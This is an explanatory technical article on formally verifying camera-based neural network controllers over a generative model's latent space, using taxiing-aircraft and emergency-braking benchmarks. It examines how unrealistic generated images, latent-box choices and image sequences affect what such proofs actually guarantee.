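# Unrealistic counterexamples and vacuous guarantees in latent-space verification of perception

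## What does a proof over a generator's latent space prove?

Latent-space verification is a method for proving that a machine that steers by camera images will stay safe. The machine's controller contains a neural network that turns each image into an estimate of the machine's position or directly into a command such as a steering angle. Testing runs the controller on many images and counts the failures, while formal verification aims to prove mathematically that the controller is safe for every input in a stated set. For a camera, researchers get that set from a generative model, a second neural network that produces artificial images. They then prove safety for every image that the generative model can produce from a bounded range of its own inputs.

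Researchers have done this for small systems, such as an aircraft taxiing along a runway and a car braking for an obstacle. But the proof covers only images the generative model can produce, while the deployed system will receive images from a camera. If the model produces images no camera would take, a reported failure may never occur in deployment. The proof also leaves out any camera images the model cannot produce, and the dangerous ones may be among them.

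### Why nobody can write down the camera's images

A proof needs an exact statement of the inputs it covers. This is easy for a controller that receives plain numbers, such as a distance between 0 and 60 metres and a speed between 0 and 30 metres per second. An image is also a list of numbers, one brightness per pixel, but letting every pixel take any value includes far too many unrealistic images. Even at 8 pixels high and 16 wide, in 256 shades of grey, there are 256¹²⁸ possible images, roughly 10³⁰⁸, and nearly all of them are static. Any realistic controller will do something dangerous on some of that static, so the property is false for an uninteresting reason.

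The proof needs a definition of the small subset of images that a camera could produce, and nobody has one. *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for building specifications out of simulators, points out that any array of pixels is technically an image, but that few arrays make sense and one cannot describe which. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of a specification for "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead". The pixels depend on that distance, but also on the car's appearance, the weather and whatever else is on the road, and no formula lists the combinations.

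One response is to specify the behaviour of the whole machine instead of its perception. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for analysing systems with AI components, does this on the grounds that a formal specification for perception is "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to write. The specification can then require that a vehicle stop before it hits a car, without defining what it means to recognise a car correctly. This is useful, and all the systems below do it, but it addresses only the output side of the problem. Someone still has to state which images reach the controller.

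A runway or a lane marking has a known shape, so equations can predict where its edges fall in the picture. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that such geometric models struggle in less structured surroundings. Another option is to start from a real photograph and prove that small pixel changes do not alter the network's output. This guarantee covers only images close to one of a finite set of photographs.

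### A generator in place of the camera

In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Fijalkow and Gupta (2019) asked how to "quantify over all real-life images" for classifiers of handwritten digits. They trained a model that produces digit images, connected its output to the classifier's input, and treated the pair as one network. "All images" then becomes "all inputs to the image model", each of which is a short list of numbers.

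Katz, Corso, Strong and Kochenderfer brought the idea into a control loop, and Cai and colleagues later extended their work. In the original work, the aircraft taxis at a constant 5 metres per second. Its state consists of the crosstrack position p, its distance from the runway's centreline, and the heading error θ, the angle between its nose and that line. A camera on the wing takes colour images of 200 × 360 pixels, which the researchers shrink to 8 × 16 greyscale pixels to keep the verification feasible. A small network estimates p and θ from the shrunken image. Once a second, a fixed rule sets the steering angle to −0.74 times the estimated p minus 0.44 times the estimated θ. A one-metre error in the estimated position therefore shifts the steering by about three quarters of a degree.

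To replace the camera, the researchers trained a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN). Its generator G takes a state s and a few random numbers z, and outputs an image. Its discriminator takes an image and a state, and scores how likely the image is to have come from the camera. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate camera images from generated ones, and adjusts the generator to produce images that score as camera images. After training, the proof needs only the generator. Unlike the camera, G(s, z) is an explicit function from states to images, and although it is long, it is built from operations that verification software can handle.

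The random numbers z are called latent variables, or latents. Two photographs taken in the same state can differ, for instance because the aircraft has rolled farther down the runway, and the latents let the generator reproduce such differences. Training determines which variation each latent controls, and one latent may control a mixture of several. The latents are usually drawn from an unbounded distribution, so the researcher must also choose an interval for each one. These intervals form the latent box Z. The taxiing system has two latents, each ranging from −0.8 to 0.8. The proof does not cover images that require a latent value outside the box.

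Katz and colleagues also replaced the taxiing system's original cGAN generator, which was too large to verify easily, with a smaller, simpler network trained to imitate its output. The proof is about this smaller network. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives the sizes as 2.76 million parameters for the original generator and 232,000 for the smaller network.

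### The property, one step at a time

Write C for the controller, f for the equations of motion, and S for a cell, a small rectangle of states. The property for a single step is:

*for all s in S and all z in Z, the next state f(s, C(G(s, z))) is safe.*

Here G(s, z) is an image, C turns it into a command, and f moves the aircraft. Connecting the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs (p, θ and the two latents), whereas the controller alone had 128. The verifier computes an interval guaranteed to contain every steering angle this network can output for any state in the cell and any latents in the box. The interval may be wider than the true range, but the result counts as a proof because no possible output falls outside it.

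Fijalkow and Gupta require only that a classifier handle a randomly drawn latent vector correctly with at least some set probability, say 99%. The latent-box property must hold for all z, so a single bad latent value in a corner of the box makes it false, however rarely training would have drawn that value.

Proving that the next state is safe is also not enough, because an aircraft near the runway's edge with its nose pointing outwards is still on the runway one step later, even if it is about to leave. Reachability analysis addresses this by following all possible states forward in time. Katz and colleagues divide the state space into a grid of 128 × 128 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each starting cell, the verifier bounds the steering angle. The equations of motion turn that bound into a rectangle of possible next states, and every cell the rectangle touches counts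 as reachable. The procedure then repeats from all those cells until it reaches a time limit or the set of reachable cells stops changing. In the second case, the result also holds for all later times, because no new cells can enter the set.

Each time the analysis rounds up to whole grid cells, it adds states that the aircraft cannot reach. When Cai and colleagues followed a single starting cell for two steps, the original procedure gave 55 reachable cells. Part of the excess came from treating state and command as unrelated. The calculation paired the largest heading error in a cell with the largest steering angle, which the controller might never do, since its rule gives a smaller angle for a larger estimated heading error. Tracking which command goes with which state cut the count to 40. Analysing both steps as one network, without rounding to the grid in between, cut it to 25.

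The latents may take any value in the box at every step, regardless of their previous values. This freedom is harmless for a proof, because the proof also covers steady conditions. It matters more for a reported failure, which may require the scene to change abruptly between frames in a way no runway would.

### Three possible outcomes

A verifier can reach one of three results for a cell. The cell is *verified* if the computed bounds prove the property for every state in it and every latent value in the box. It is *falsified* if a search finds a counterexample, meaning a concrete starting state and concrete latents from which the simulated machine ends up unsafe. The result is *inconclusive* if the bounds are too loose to prove safety and the search finds no counterexample.

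Papers differ slightly on when a cell counts as unsafe. For Akinwande and colleagues, one unsafe trajectory falsifies a whole cell, even if other states in it are safe. Geng and colleagues call a cell violating only if all its states fail, and count a cell that mixes safe and unsafe states as unknown. They distinguish these mixed cells from loose ones, where every state behaves alike but the bounds are too wide to establish it. Splitting the cell helps in both cases, though the useful splits differ. In the braking system described below, loose bounds left 38% of the cells undecided until the procedure of Akinwande and colleagues resolved them in 2026.

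A counterexample is the easiest of the three to check, since anyone can run the networks on it. The annual competition for verification tools depends on this. Under the rules reported by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for a timeout or an unknown, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. If tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply the input, which the organisers run through the network themselves. Two of the competition's benchmarks contain generators from the taxiing and braking systems, so their counterexamples include latent values. The organisers accept such a counterexample if the network's output breaks the stated bound. They don't score whether the generated image resembles a runway or a road, which is reasonable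 because the competition tests the tools. But an engineer deciding whether to fix the controller needs to know whether the image is realistic.

### What the taxiing proof established

For every start within 10 metres of the runway centreline and within 10 degrees of its direction, Katz and colleagues proved that their aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges lie 10 metres to either side, and that it ends up near the centreline. The second result holds because the set of reachable cells shrinks and settles around the centreline.

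Cai and colleagues repeated the proof with their tighter methods. The original procedure settled on 661 reachable cells after 22 seconds of taxiing. Keeping state and command linked gave 383 cells, also after 22 seconds, and the two-step analysis gave 240 after 26 seconds. The original result therefore had 175% more cells than the two-step result. The two-step analysis took about 3,955 hours of computing, compared with 51 for the one-step version.

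All three calculations use the same generator and the same latent box, so they cover the same images. The drop from 661 cells to 240 makes the result more precise, but more computing would not extend the proof to any more real photographs. A smaller reachable set gives a stronger guarantee only for an aircraft whose images come from the generator. This is easy to overlook because so much of the work in the field goes into tightening bounds.

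The researchers acknowledge this limit. Katz and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the images their generator models. Cai and colleagues write that "safety of the cGAN does not guarantee safety in the real world", and present their method as an analysis that goes beyond simulation and tests. Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee connects their image model to the camera it replaces. In the taxiing system, the training images come from the flight simulator X-Plane rather than a real camera.

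### The braking system

Much of the evidence on how these proofs go wrong comes from a second system, the emergency brake of Cai and colleagues, which must stop a car before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The state consists of the distance to the obstacle, from 0 to 60 metres, and the car's speed, from 0 to 30 metres per second. A 100 × 100 grid divides this state space into cells of 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. The images imitate the view from a car in the driving simulator CARLA. They have 32 × 32 pixels, in grey or colour, and the colour generator outputs 24 times as many values as the taxiing generator.

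One network estimates the distance from the image, and another uses that estimate and the car's true speed to set the brake 20 times a second. The generator therefore needs only the distance as its state input, along with four latents that each range from −0.01 to 0.01. In the colour version, both the generator and the controller use attention layers (the building blocks of transformer networks), which are harder to bound.

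In some cells, the benchmark's physics makes a collision unavoidable. Akinwande and colleagues took the car's deceleration from the released model, which gives 2.53 metres per second squared with the brake untouched and 7.93 with the brake fully on. At full braking, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop. By the same arithmetic, the car cannot avoid the obstacle from a little under a third of the grid's area, whatever the camera shows. A counterexample there is genuine even if its image is nonsense. The images matter in the rest of the grid, where avoiding the obstacle depends on how well the distance is estimated.

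### Real images and generated images

We can state precisely how the proof relates to the camera by defining two sets of images. Akinwande and colleagues write the camera as a function h(s, ξ), where ξ is everything outside the state s that affects the picture, such as lighting and weather. The *real image set* R(s) contains every image h(s, ξ) that the camera could take in state s. The *generated image set* G(s, Z) contains every image the generator produces in state s from latents in the box.

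A proof can cover the generated set because that set has an exact definition. The real set, R(s), is defined only in principle. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), a study of vision-based aircraft landing, treats the environment and the perception system as a black box that one can run and collect outputs from but not analyse. A person can therefore show that an image belongs to R(s) by photographing it, but can never strictly prove that a generated image is impossible.

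Where the sets of generated and real images overlap, a verified cell means that the controller handles those real images safely, and a counterexample built from them is a hazard the machine could meet. But the overlap has to include near matches. With two latents, the generated images for one state form at most a two-dimensional sheet in a 128-dimensional space, and a photograph that differs from every image on the sheet by even one shade of grey in one pixel is not on it. People who rely on these proofs assume that the controller gives nearly the same command for images close to the sheet as for those on it, which the latent-space proof does not check.

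Images in G(s, Z) that the real camera would never take do not weaken a finished proof, which covers them along with the rest, but they make the proof harder to obtain. If the controller fails on one of them, the verifier reports a counterexample that the real machine could never meet, and the cell counts as falsified although the aircraft or car would have been safe. Even without an outright failure, the extra images can widen the range of possible commands until the bounds no longer exclude an accident, and a true statement about the real machine goes unproved. Geng and colleagues argue that this happens because the latents lack physical meaning, which leads researchers to set conservatively wide intervals, and the verifier then has to allow for far more images than the camera would ever take. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) had already warned that a model allowing more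 behaviour than the real environment shows is likely to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice.

The images only in R(s) are more dangerous because nothing in the verifier's output points to them. Suppose the braking generator's training data included no low sun, and the generator cannot produce its glare. The verifier could then verify every cell even though the deployed car misjudges distances every clear evening. The proof would be correct but would not cover glare, and a reader who sees only the list of verified cells could not tell.

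Fijalkow and Gupta had already stated both requirements as assumptions: the model must produce a wide variety of images, and almost all of them must be realistic. They ran a small test of the second by showing 100 generated digits to five people. The viewers identified 96 correctly, and the other four were either nonsense images or misread. An estimate of average accuracy can tolerate an error of four in a hundred and subtract it. A proof over a box must also hold for those four images, and a search for counterexamples will tend to find images like them.

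*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) provides two measures for image models in general that correspond to the two mismatches. Precision is the fraction of generated images that are realistic. Recall is the fraction of the training images' region of image space that the generator covers. Both are useful for comparing generators, but they are fractions, and one image is enough to break a property or cause a crash. Recall also compares the generator with its training data, so conditions missing from that data, like the low sun, do not lower the score.

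Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the task's domain, and note in a footnote that this differs from realism. A digitally altered picture of a dog may look unreal and still be recognisable as an animal. In the taxiing system, a smeared runway image from which a person could still read the aircraft's position would be valid but unrealistic. A failure on it might reveal a weakness in the network, but the aircraft will not meet that image. A picture taken in dense fog can be realistic but invalid because nobody could judge a distance from it, and a failure on that picture is a hazard.

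Whether an image belongs to R(s) also depends on the state. Suppose the generator receives a distance of 30 metres but draws an obstacle that appears to be 20 metres away. The image is realistic and valid, and a camera could well have taken it at 20 metres, but as an image for 30 metres it belongs only to the generated set. If the controller brakes as it should for an obstacle at 20 metres, the verifier will still record the command as the response to a state 10 metres farther back, so the generator's mistake affects any verdict on that cell, safe or unsafe.

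## Why does the latent box contain images no camera would take?

A generator whose images almost always look realistic can still produce impossible ones from some points in the latent box, and the proof has to cover those too.

### Average quality and the worst point

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained the taxiing generator on a random state and two random latents, each drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. They adjusted the generator to lower the average of log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is real. An image with D = 0.5 adds log 0.5, or −0.69, to the average, while an obvious fake, with D close to 0, adds almost nothing.

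Suppose that every latent vector gives an image with D = 0.5, except in a patch covering one ten-thousandth of the latent square, where the images are obvious fakes. The patch raises the generator's average loss, log(1 − D), by only 0.00007, so fixing it would barely improve the loss. The patch is also rarely sampled. Katz and colleagues had 10,000 camera images and trained in batches of 256, so if each pass over the data draws one latent vector per camera image, the patch comes up about once per pass, alongside 255 other images. And because log(1 − D) is nearly flat where D is close to 0, the most obvious fakes have the least effect on the generator's training.

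The second stage of training also used an average. It trained the smaller network, which is the one used in the proof, to match the larger generator's images at random states and latents. The loss was the mean error plus a term for the discriminator's score.

The verifier accounts for every point in the latent box instead of averaging over them. If images from the bad patch shift the controller's position estimate by 4 metres, the steering angle changes by about 3 degrees, and the computed interval has to include the changed angle. All 16,384 cells use the same latent box, so one bad patch can widen the interval in every cell.

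When Katz and colleagues tested their generator, the controller's estimates were about as noisy on generated images as on camera images, and simulated taxi runs from nine starting positions went well with both. But when they analysed their first verification results, they found that the generator often produced images with artifacts when a latent was near the edge of its range, so they cut the box to ±0.8. They don't explain why the artifacts were more common there. One likely reason is that the output at a latent vector depends partly on training at nearby vectors, and a vector at the edge has neighbours on only one side.

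### Images between two kinds of scene

Some impossible images follow from the mathematics of the generator, though better training might fix others. The generator is a continuous function, meaning that a small enough change in the latents makes only a small change in the image. Continuous functions map connected sets (roughly, sets that are all in one piece) to connected sets. The latent box is connected, so the images generated from it in a given state also form a connected set. If the real images for that state fall into separate groups with a gap between them, the generator must either leave out all but one group or put images in the gap.

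Suppose a generator has one latent, z, running from −1 to 1, and four of its pixels lie along the runway's centreline. Painted dashes have brightness 0.9 and bare asphalt 0.4. At z = 1 the generator draws a dash across all four pixels, and at z = −1 it draws none. As z moves between these values, each pixel must pass through every brightness between 0.4 and 0.9. If the generator brightens all four together, then at some z they all have brightness 0.65, and the image shows a faint dash, halfway in brightness between asphalt and paint.

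A camera on a rolling aircraft would instead see the dash enter the view from one end, so halfway through, the four pixels would have values 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. Real images therefore connect runway views with and without a dash, and a generator could learn to slide the dash into view instead of fading it in, but continuity alone doesn't force it to. If it fades the dash in over a narrow range of z, the average loss hardly changes, and the controller may respond to a partly faded dash in any way, because its training data contained none.

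In other scenes, the obstacle ahead may be a car or a lorry, and no series of real vehicles gradually turns one into the other. A generator that draws both from one box must therefore also draw hybrids. The proof in *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (Luzi, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2020) requires the groups of real images to be a positive distance apart. Being separate isn't enough, since the negative and the positive numbers are separate sets that come arbitrarily close to each other at zero.

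The width of the in-between region depends on how steep the generator is. Let D now be the distance between two groups of images, and L the most the image can change per unit of latent change. Crossing the gap takes a latent distance of at least D/L. In the runway example, the images with and without the dash differ by 0.5 in each of four pixels, a Euclidean distance of 1. If no real images lay between them and L were 10, the crossing would take a latent distance of at least 0.1, which is 5% of the latent's range of 2. With L = 100 it would take at least 0.5%, and it stays above zero for any finite L.

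Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, derived a limit on realism from this for latents drawn from a normal distribution. If the real images form two equally likely groups and the generator samples both equally, the fraction α of its images that are realistic must satisfy

*α + (D / (L√(2π))) · exp(−Φ⁻¹(α/2)² / 2) ≤ 1,*

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For D/L = 0.5, this gives α of at most about 0.81, so at least 19% of the generated images belong to neither group. With more groups the limit falls, and in a two-dimensional test with 25 widely separated groups the realistic fraction came close to zero.

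They argue that training makes the generator steeper in the gaps, so that fewer random draws land there and fewer bad images result. In a test with nine clusters of points, the bad samples were all among the 30% drawn from the steepest parts of the latent space. For generators trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, the steepest samples included shapes between a "0" and a "6" and shoes that could not exist.

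A steeper generator improves failure-rate estimates made by sampling, but it doesn't help a proof, because the box still includes the gap however narrow it is. The proof may even get harder, since the image changes a great deal over a short latent interval and the verifier has to split that interval finely to get useful bounds.

A generator can also avoid the gap by drawing only one group, an extreme case of mode collapse. Katz and colleagues saw something like this when they tried training a small network directly against the discriminator. The network seemed to produce only images from between the dash marks. A proof over that network would have avoided the problem of ghost dashes, but it would not have covered images with real dashes.

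Giving the generator the state as an input helps only partly. Tanielian and colleagues note that generators that receive an object's class make fewer in-between images, but a varied class such as "bubble" can still contain several groups. Similarly, runway images with and without a dash can share the same position and heading. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proposes training several generators and learning how often to use each, so that separate groups need not share one connected latent space. A verifier could then check the generators one at a time, but each would need its own proof.

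Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many steps, also produce in-between images. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) describes an experiment on one-dimensional data with several separate peaks, in which the researchers drew 100 million samples from each trained model. Some samples fell between neighbouring peaks, where the data had none. There were fewer of these when the model had more training data or the peaks were farther apart. Under Tanielian and colleagues' limit, by contrast, a wider gap forces a larger share of bad images for a given steepness.

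### Holes in an autoencoder's latent space

Researchers have also tried variational autoencoders (VAEs) as generators in place of a camera. A VAE has an encoder, which maps each training image to a narrow distribution over latent values, and a decoder, which maps latent values back to an image. The two networks are trained together to reconstruct the images accurately, while a second loss term, the KL term, pushes the encoder's distributions towards a standard normal. To make a new image, one draws latent values from the standard normal and decodes them, so the decoder serves as G.

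The decoder gets feedback only on latents that the encoder produces. *Taming VAEs* (Rezende and Viola, 2018) showed that the training objective does not constrain the decoder wherever the encoder puts almost no probability for any training image. Rezende and Viola called this the "holes problem". Where the encoder's distributions for different training images overlap, the best the decoder can do is output a weighted average of those images, which looks blurred. Both are a problem for a verifier, because the decoder can output anything in a hole, and an average of two road scenes may be a scene that never existed.

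Standard practice does not remove the holes, because the KL term only encourages the clouds to fill the normal distribution. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) defines the hole problem as the resulting mismatch, in which some latents have high probability under the normal distribution but low probability under the average of all the clouds. *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (2025) confirms that the weight on the KL term controls how severe the mismatch is. A very high weight nearly eliminates it but worsens reconstruction.

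Aneja, Schwing and colleagues (2020), in *A Contrastive Learning Approach for Training Variational Autoencoder Priors*, give an idea of the effect on image quality. They tested on small photographs of faces, using a standard score that compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, where lower is better. A VAE that decoded random draws from the normal distribution scored 48.1. Their own VAE, with the same network design, scored 36.0 when it decoded latents that its encoder had computed from photographs. When they reweighted the random draws towards regions the encoder fills, the score was 41.3.

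GANs have no encoder and are trained on latents drawn from the whole range, so they don't have holes in this sense. Their weak spots are regions that were sampled during training but where the training loss did little to improve the output. Diffusion models also avoid holes, because their latents follow the intended distribution by definition, but they still produce the in-between samples described above.

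Holes also matter when researchers search a latent space for a change in behaviour. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) wanted to show people the smallest change to an Atari game image that would make a game-playing agent choose a different action. They moved through a latent space until the action changed, much as a search for counterexamples does. They expected images from holes to look unrealistic, so they added an autoencoder whose latents have to match a fixed distribution. An older method they tried for comparison produced game images full of "snow".

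### Combinations that never occur

A latent box gives each latent its own interval, so it allows every combination of their values. The latents of real images may not vary so freely. For example, an encoder might use one latent for the height of the sun and another for the length of shadows, both scaled from −1 to 1 so that a higher sun and shorter shadows get higher values. If the two values always lie within 0.1 of each other, real images fill a diagonal band that covers just under 10% of the square. The rest of the square includes a midday sun with evening shadows. With two such pairs of latents, real images would fill less than 1% of the box.

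*dpVAEs* (2019) calls latents outside the band low-posterior samples. The normal distribution makes them likely, but the encoder never produces them. The paper also describes the reverse case, in which the encoder gives real images latents that the normal distribution makes very unlikely. A box chosen to fit the normal distribution can therefore include impossible scenes and miss possible ones.

In a GAN like the taxiing generator, training draws the latents independently, so it samples every corner of the box and rewards realistic images there. The generator can produce them by giving a latent different meanings in different regions. Unrealistic images return if a researcher chooses latents with physical meanings, such as sun height and cloud cover, and sets their intervals by hand.

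The verification tools that Katz and colleagues describe accept any convex polytope (a flat-sided region without dents), so they could use the diagonal band instead of a box. But someone would first have to find out that the two latents vary together, which is hard when nobody knows what either one represents.

### What people noticed in generated chest X-rays

Some of these defects are visible. Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, verified image classifiers over ranges of latent values and tested how far they could widen the ranges before the images stopped looking real. For each of several ranges, they sampled latent values, generated 2,000 images with a GAN trained on 200,000 chest X-rays, and showed the images to workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk.

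Each worker saw pairs of one real and one generated X-ray and chose the more realistic. The images disappeared after 2 seconds according to the researchers' description, or 5 seconds according to the workers' instructions, but workers had unlimited time to answer. For ranges up to 1.0, they picked the real one close to 50% of the time, no better than guessing. For ranges of 4.0 and above, they picked it more than 70% of the time, and the researchers concluded that verified results for those ranges should not count.

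If workers always caught an obvious fake and guessed otherwise, a rate of 70% would mean that about 40% of the generated images were obvious fakes. The result at 1.0 is less reassuring for a proof than it looks, because under the same assumption, obvious fakes in 4% of the pairs would raise the rate only from 50% to 52%, which is hard to tell from chance with 2,000 answers. The workers were also not radiologists, and they saw random samples, whereas a verifier would search for the worst image in the range.

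A separate pneumonia classifier, trained on real X-rays, gave similar evidence. Its accuracy on generated images fell from 85% at a range of 0.5 to 75% at 2.0. Over the same ranges, the share of test images for which the researchers could not verify their own pneumonia classifier rose from 2% to 43%, and reached 51% at 4.0. Some of that rise may come from unrealistic images, but wider ranges also contain more real variation and loosen the verifier's bounds, and the study cannot separate these causes.

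### Realistic images in an impossible order

A proof about a moving machine covers sequences of images. The latents can change freely at every step, so a sequence can be impossible even if a camera could have taken each image in it. When Cai and colleagues analyse several steps as one network, they add two new latents per step for the taxiing aircraft and four for the braking car. Akinwande and colleagues follow a braking car for up to 238 steps, at 20 steps per second. With the four-latent generator, a run of that length can involve 952 separate latent values, while an unchanging scene would need only four.

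The mismatch is easiest to see in the image model that Akinwande and colleagues built for the colour version of the braking system. Its single latent is the sun's height, from 0 to 90 degrees. The training images came from 240 simulated drives, and the sun stayed still during each one. But the proof allows the sun to jump from the horizon to directly overhead in a twentieth of a second, and back in the next.

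The proof stays valid, since steady light is among the cases it covers. But a car that is safe under any steady light can still fail the test.

An invented controller, combined with the braking system's own physics, can illustrate this. The car is 40 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 metres per second. In low sun, the controller misjudges the distance and does not brake between 40 and 28 metres from the obstacle. In high sun, it makes the same mistake between 28 and 16 metres. Otherwise it brakes fully. If the sun stays low or stays high, the car stops after about 33 metres, with more than 6 to spare. But if the sun is low for the first 12 metres and high afterwards, the car does not brake over either stretch and hits the obstacle at about 5 metres per second. The verifier would report a counterexample in which every image is realistic but the sun jumps from low to high during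 a single approach.

Some sudden changes do happen, though. A car leaving an underpass can go from dark to bright within a few frames, and a proof that held the light constant would leave that out. For the taxiing aircraft, choosing new latents at each step makes more sense, because they partly represent whether a centreline dash is in view, and the aircraft rolls 5 metres between images. But the dashes should come and go in a regular pattern, and the proof allows any order.

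Researchers could limit how fast the latents change, but with their methods this would take much more computation. Within a block of steps analysed as one network, all the steps could share the same latents. At the end of the block, the analysis rounds the result to cells of the state grid, which loses track of which latents led to each cell. Keeping that information would require adding the latents to the state. Dividing four latents into ten intervals each would multiply the number of cells by 10,000. Cai and colleagues already warn that computing time could grow exponentially once a system has more than two state variables. They mention GANs that generate video as a future direction, and say these will also need faster verification.

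In the colour braking system, the jumping sun seems to have caused few failures so far. Akinwande and colleagues found an unsafe run in 3,498 of 10,000 cells (35%). A collision is unavoidable in about 31.5% of the grid's area, and some of the difference comes from boundary cells that also contain safe states. However, their search mostly drew latents at random, which rarely produces the worst sequence. Another 1,825 cells remain unresolved, nearly all because the researchers had not yet analysed them.

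## What is lost when the latent box is made smaller?

The simplest way to remove impossible images is to shrink the latent box, as Katz and colleagues did when they cut the taxiing box to ±0.8. A smaller box is also easier to verify, because its images usually vary less and the verifier's bounds get tighter. But the proof no longer covers images outside the box, and a camera might take some of those.

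Box mass measures how much of the generator's training range a box keeps. It is the probability that a latent vector drawn from the training distribution falls inside the box. When the latents are drawn independently, it is the product of the probabilities that each latent falls within its own side of the box.

### The taxiing box and the braking box

The taxiing generator was trained with two latents, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, but the proof covers only values between −0.8 and 0.8. Each latent falls in that range with probability 0.8, so both do with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and the proof leaves out 36% of the training distribution.

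The loss is larger over a whole taxi run, because the proof applies only if every image comes from the box. At one image a second, a 16-second run has 16 images. If new latents were drawn from the full range for each image, all 16 would fall inside the box with probability 0.64¹⁶, or about 0.0008. The aircraft may well be safe in the other runs, but the proof does not cover them.

The braking system's box is far smaller. Cai and colleagues list the generator's four latents as draws from a standard normal distribution, but they verified the system only for latents between −0.01 and 0.01. A standard normal value falls in that interval with probability 0.00798, so all four do with probability 0.00798⁴, or about 4 × 10⁻⁹, which is one draw in 250 million. A typical latent vector has a length of about 1.9, while the farthest corner of the box is only 0.02 from the centre.

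The image probably changes very little within such a box. Suppose raising one latent from −2 to 2 turned a pixel evenly from black to white. The box spans 1/200 of that range, so the pixel would change by just over one of 256 shades of grey. Unless the generator's output changes much faster than this near zero, the braking proof covers roughly one picture for each distance.

The same limit applies to the most complete result on this system. Akinwande and colleagues settled all 10,000 cells of the grey-image version, verifying 6,536 and falsifying 3,464, with the latents kept within ±0.01. In a larger box, the verified cells might not stay verified, but the falsified cells would stay falsified because the box would still contain the latents that caused the failure.

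Akinwande and colleagues also compared simulated camera images with the generator's images at the centre of the latent range, which are the ones the proof covers. The root-mean-square error was 0.186 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They found that the generator gets the scene's average brightness right but loses its structure. Some of this error may come from the test images, which include many sun heights and may differ from the unpublished images that Cai and colleagues trained on.

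Cai and colleagues do not explain why they chose 0.01. They write in their conclusion that wider latent ranges, more latents, sharper images and more state variables "will all require further improvements to scalability".

Part of the difficulty is that their analysis divides the states into cells but not the latent box, so the bounds for each cell have to allow for every latent value in the box. Geng and colleagues found that with a two-latent generator, the computed range of trajectories stayed wide even when the starting states filled only 1% of their full range in each dimension. A researcher could divide the latent box too, but covering ±2 in all four latents with pieces the size of Cai and colleagues' box would take 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, pieces for each of the 10,000 cells. Larger pieces would be enough where the image changes slowly, but a researcher would first have to find those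 regions.

How much a proof leaves out depends on the latent distribution as well as the width of the box. Geng and colleagues trained their own braking generator on two latents between −0.05 and 0.05 and verified it over that whole range. Their intervals are only five times as wide as those of Cai and colleagues, but their box mass is 100%.

### More latents, less mass

Box mass also falls as the number of latents grows, even if every interval stays the same. A standard normal value lies between −2 and 2 about 95.45% of the time. With 10 independent latents, all of them lie in that range in 0.9545¹⁰ ≈ 63% of draws, and with 64 latents this drops to 5%. The last column below gives the interval each latent would need to keep the box mass at 95%.

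| Number of latents | Box mass at ±2 | Interval needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | ±2.24 |
| 4 | 83% | ±2.49 |
| 10 | 63% | ±2.80 |
| 64 | 5% | ±3.35 |

The 5% figure may overstate the loss. A typical draw of 64 latents has about three values beyond ±2, often only just beyond, and moving them back to the edge of the box may hardly change the image. Widening each interval from ±2 to ±3.35 would recover nearly all the lost mass, but it would loosen the verifier's bounds.

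A box also fits the normal distribution poorly in its corners. With 64 latents, nearly all draws lie at a distance of about 8 from the origin, while the corners of the ±2 box lie at a distance of 16. In a corner, all 64 latents take an extreme value at once, which practically never happens in training. The ±2 box leaves out 95% of training draws, and the proof still has to cover combinations that the generator was not trained on.

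### When a small box loses little

A proof can cover many kinds of image even when its box mass is low. If the generator ignores one latent, a researcher can narrow that latent's interval to a single value without losing any images. A small part of the latent space can also contain an example of every kind of image if many latent vectors give nearly the same image.

The taxiing box may be such a case. Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest generated image to each of their 10,000 training images. They measured recall as the share of training images with a match within a chosen distance, where a distance of 1 corresponds to turning a single pixel from black to white. They report that cutting the box to ±0.8 did not significantly degrade the generator by this measure, so the discarded 36% of the box apparently added few images that resembled the training data. But recall can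 miss a small loss, since it would fall by just 0.2 percentage points if the cut removed the only good match for 20 training images.

Even a latent box that covers 100% of the probability mass doesn't guarantee varied images. The taxiing image generator seemed to draw only the runway between the centerline dashes, so widening the box would not have added the dashes.

Neither Cai and colleagues nor Akinwande and colleagues report a recall test for the braking generator, but the proof covers very little variation whether the generator's latents affect the image strongly or hardly at all. If the effect is strong, the proof leaves out nearly everything the generator can draw. If it is weak, the box leaves out little, but the generator draws about one picture for each distance, with hardly any variation in lighting, weather or the obstacle's appearance.

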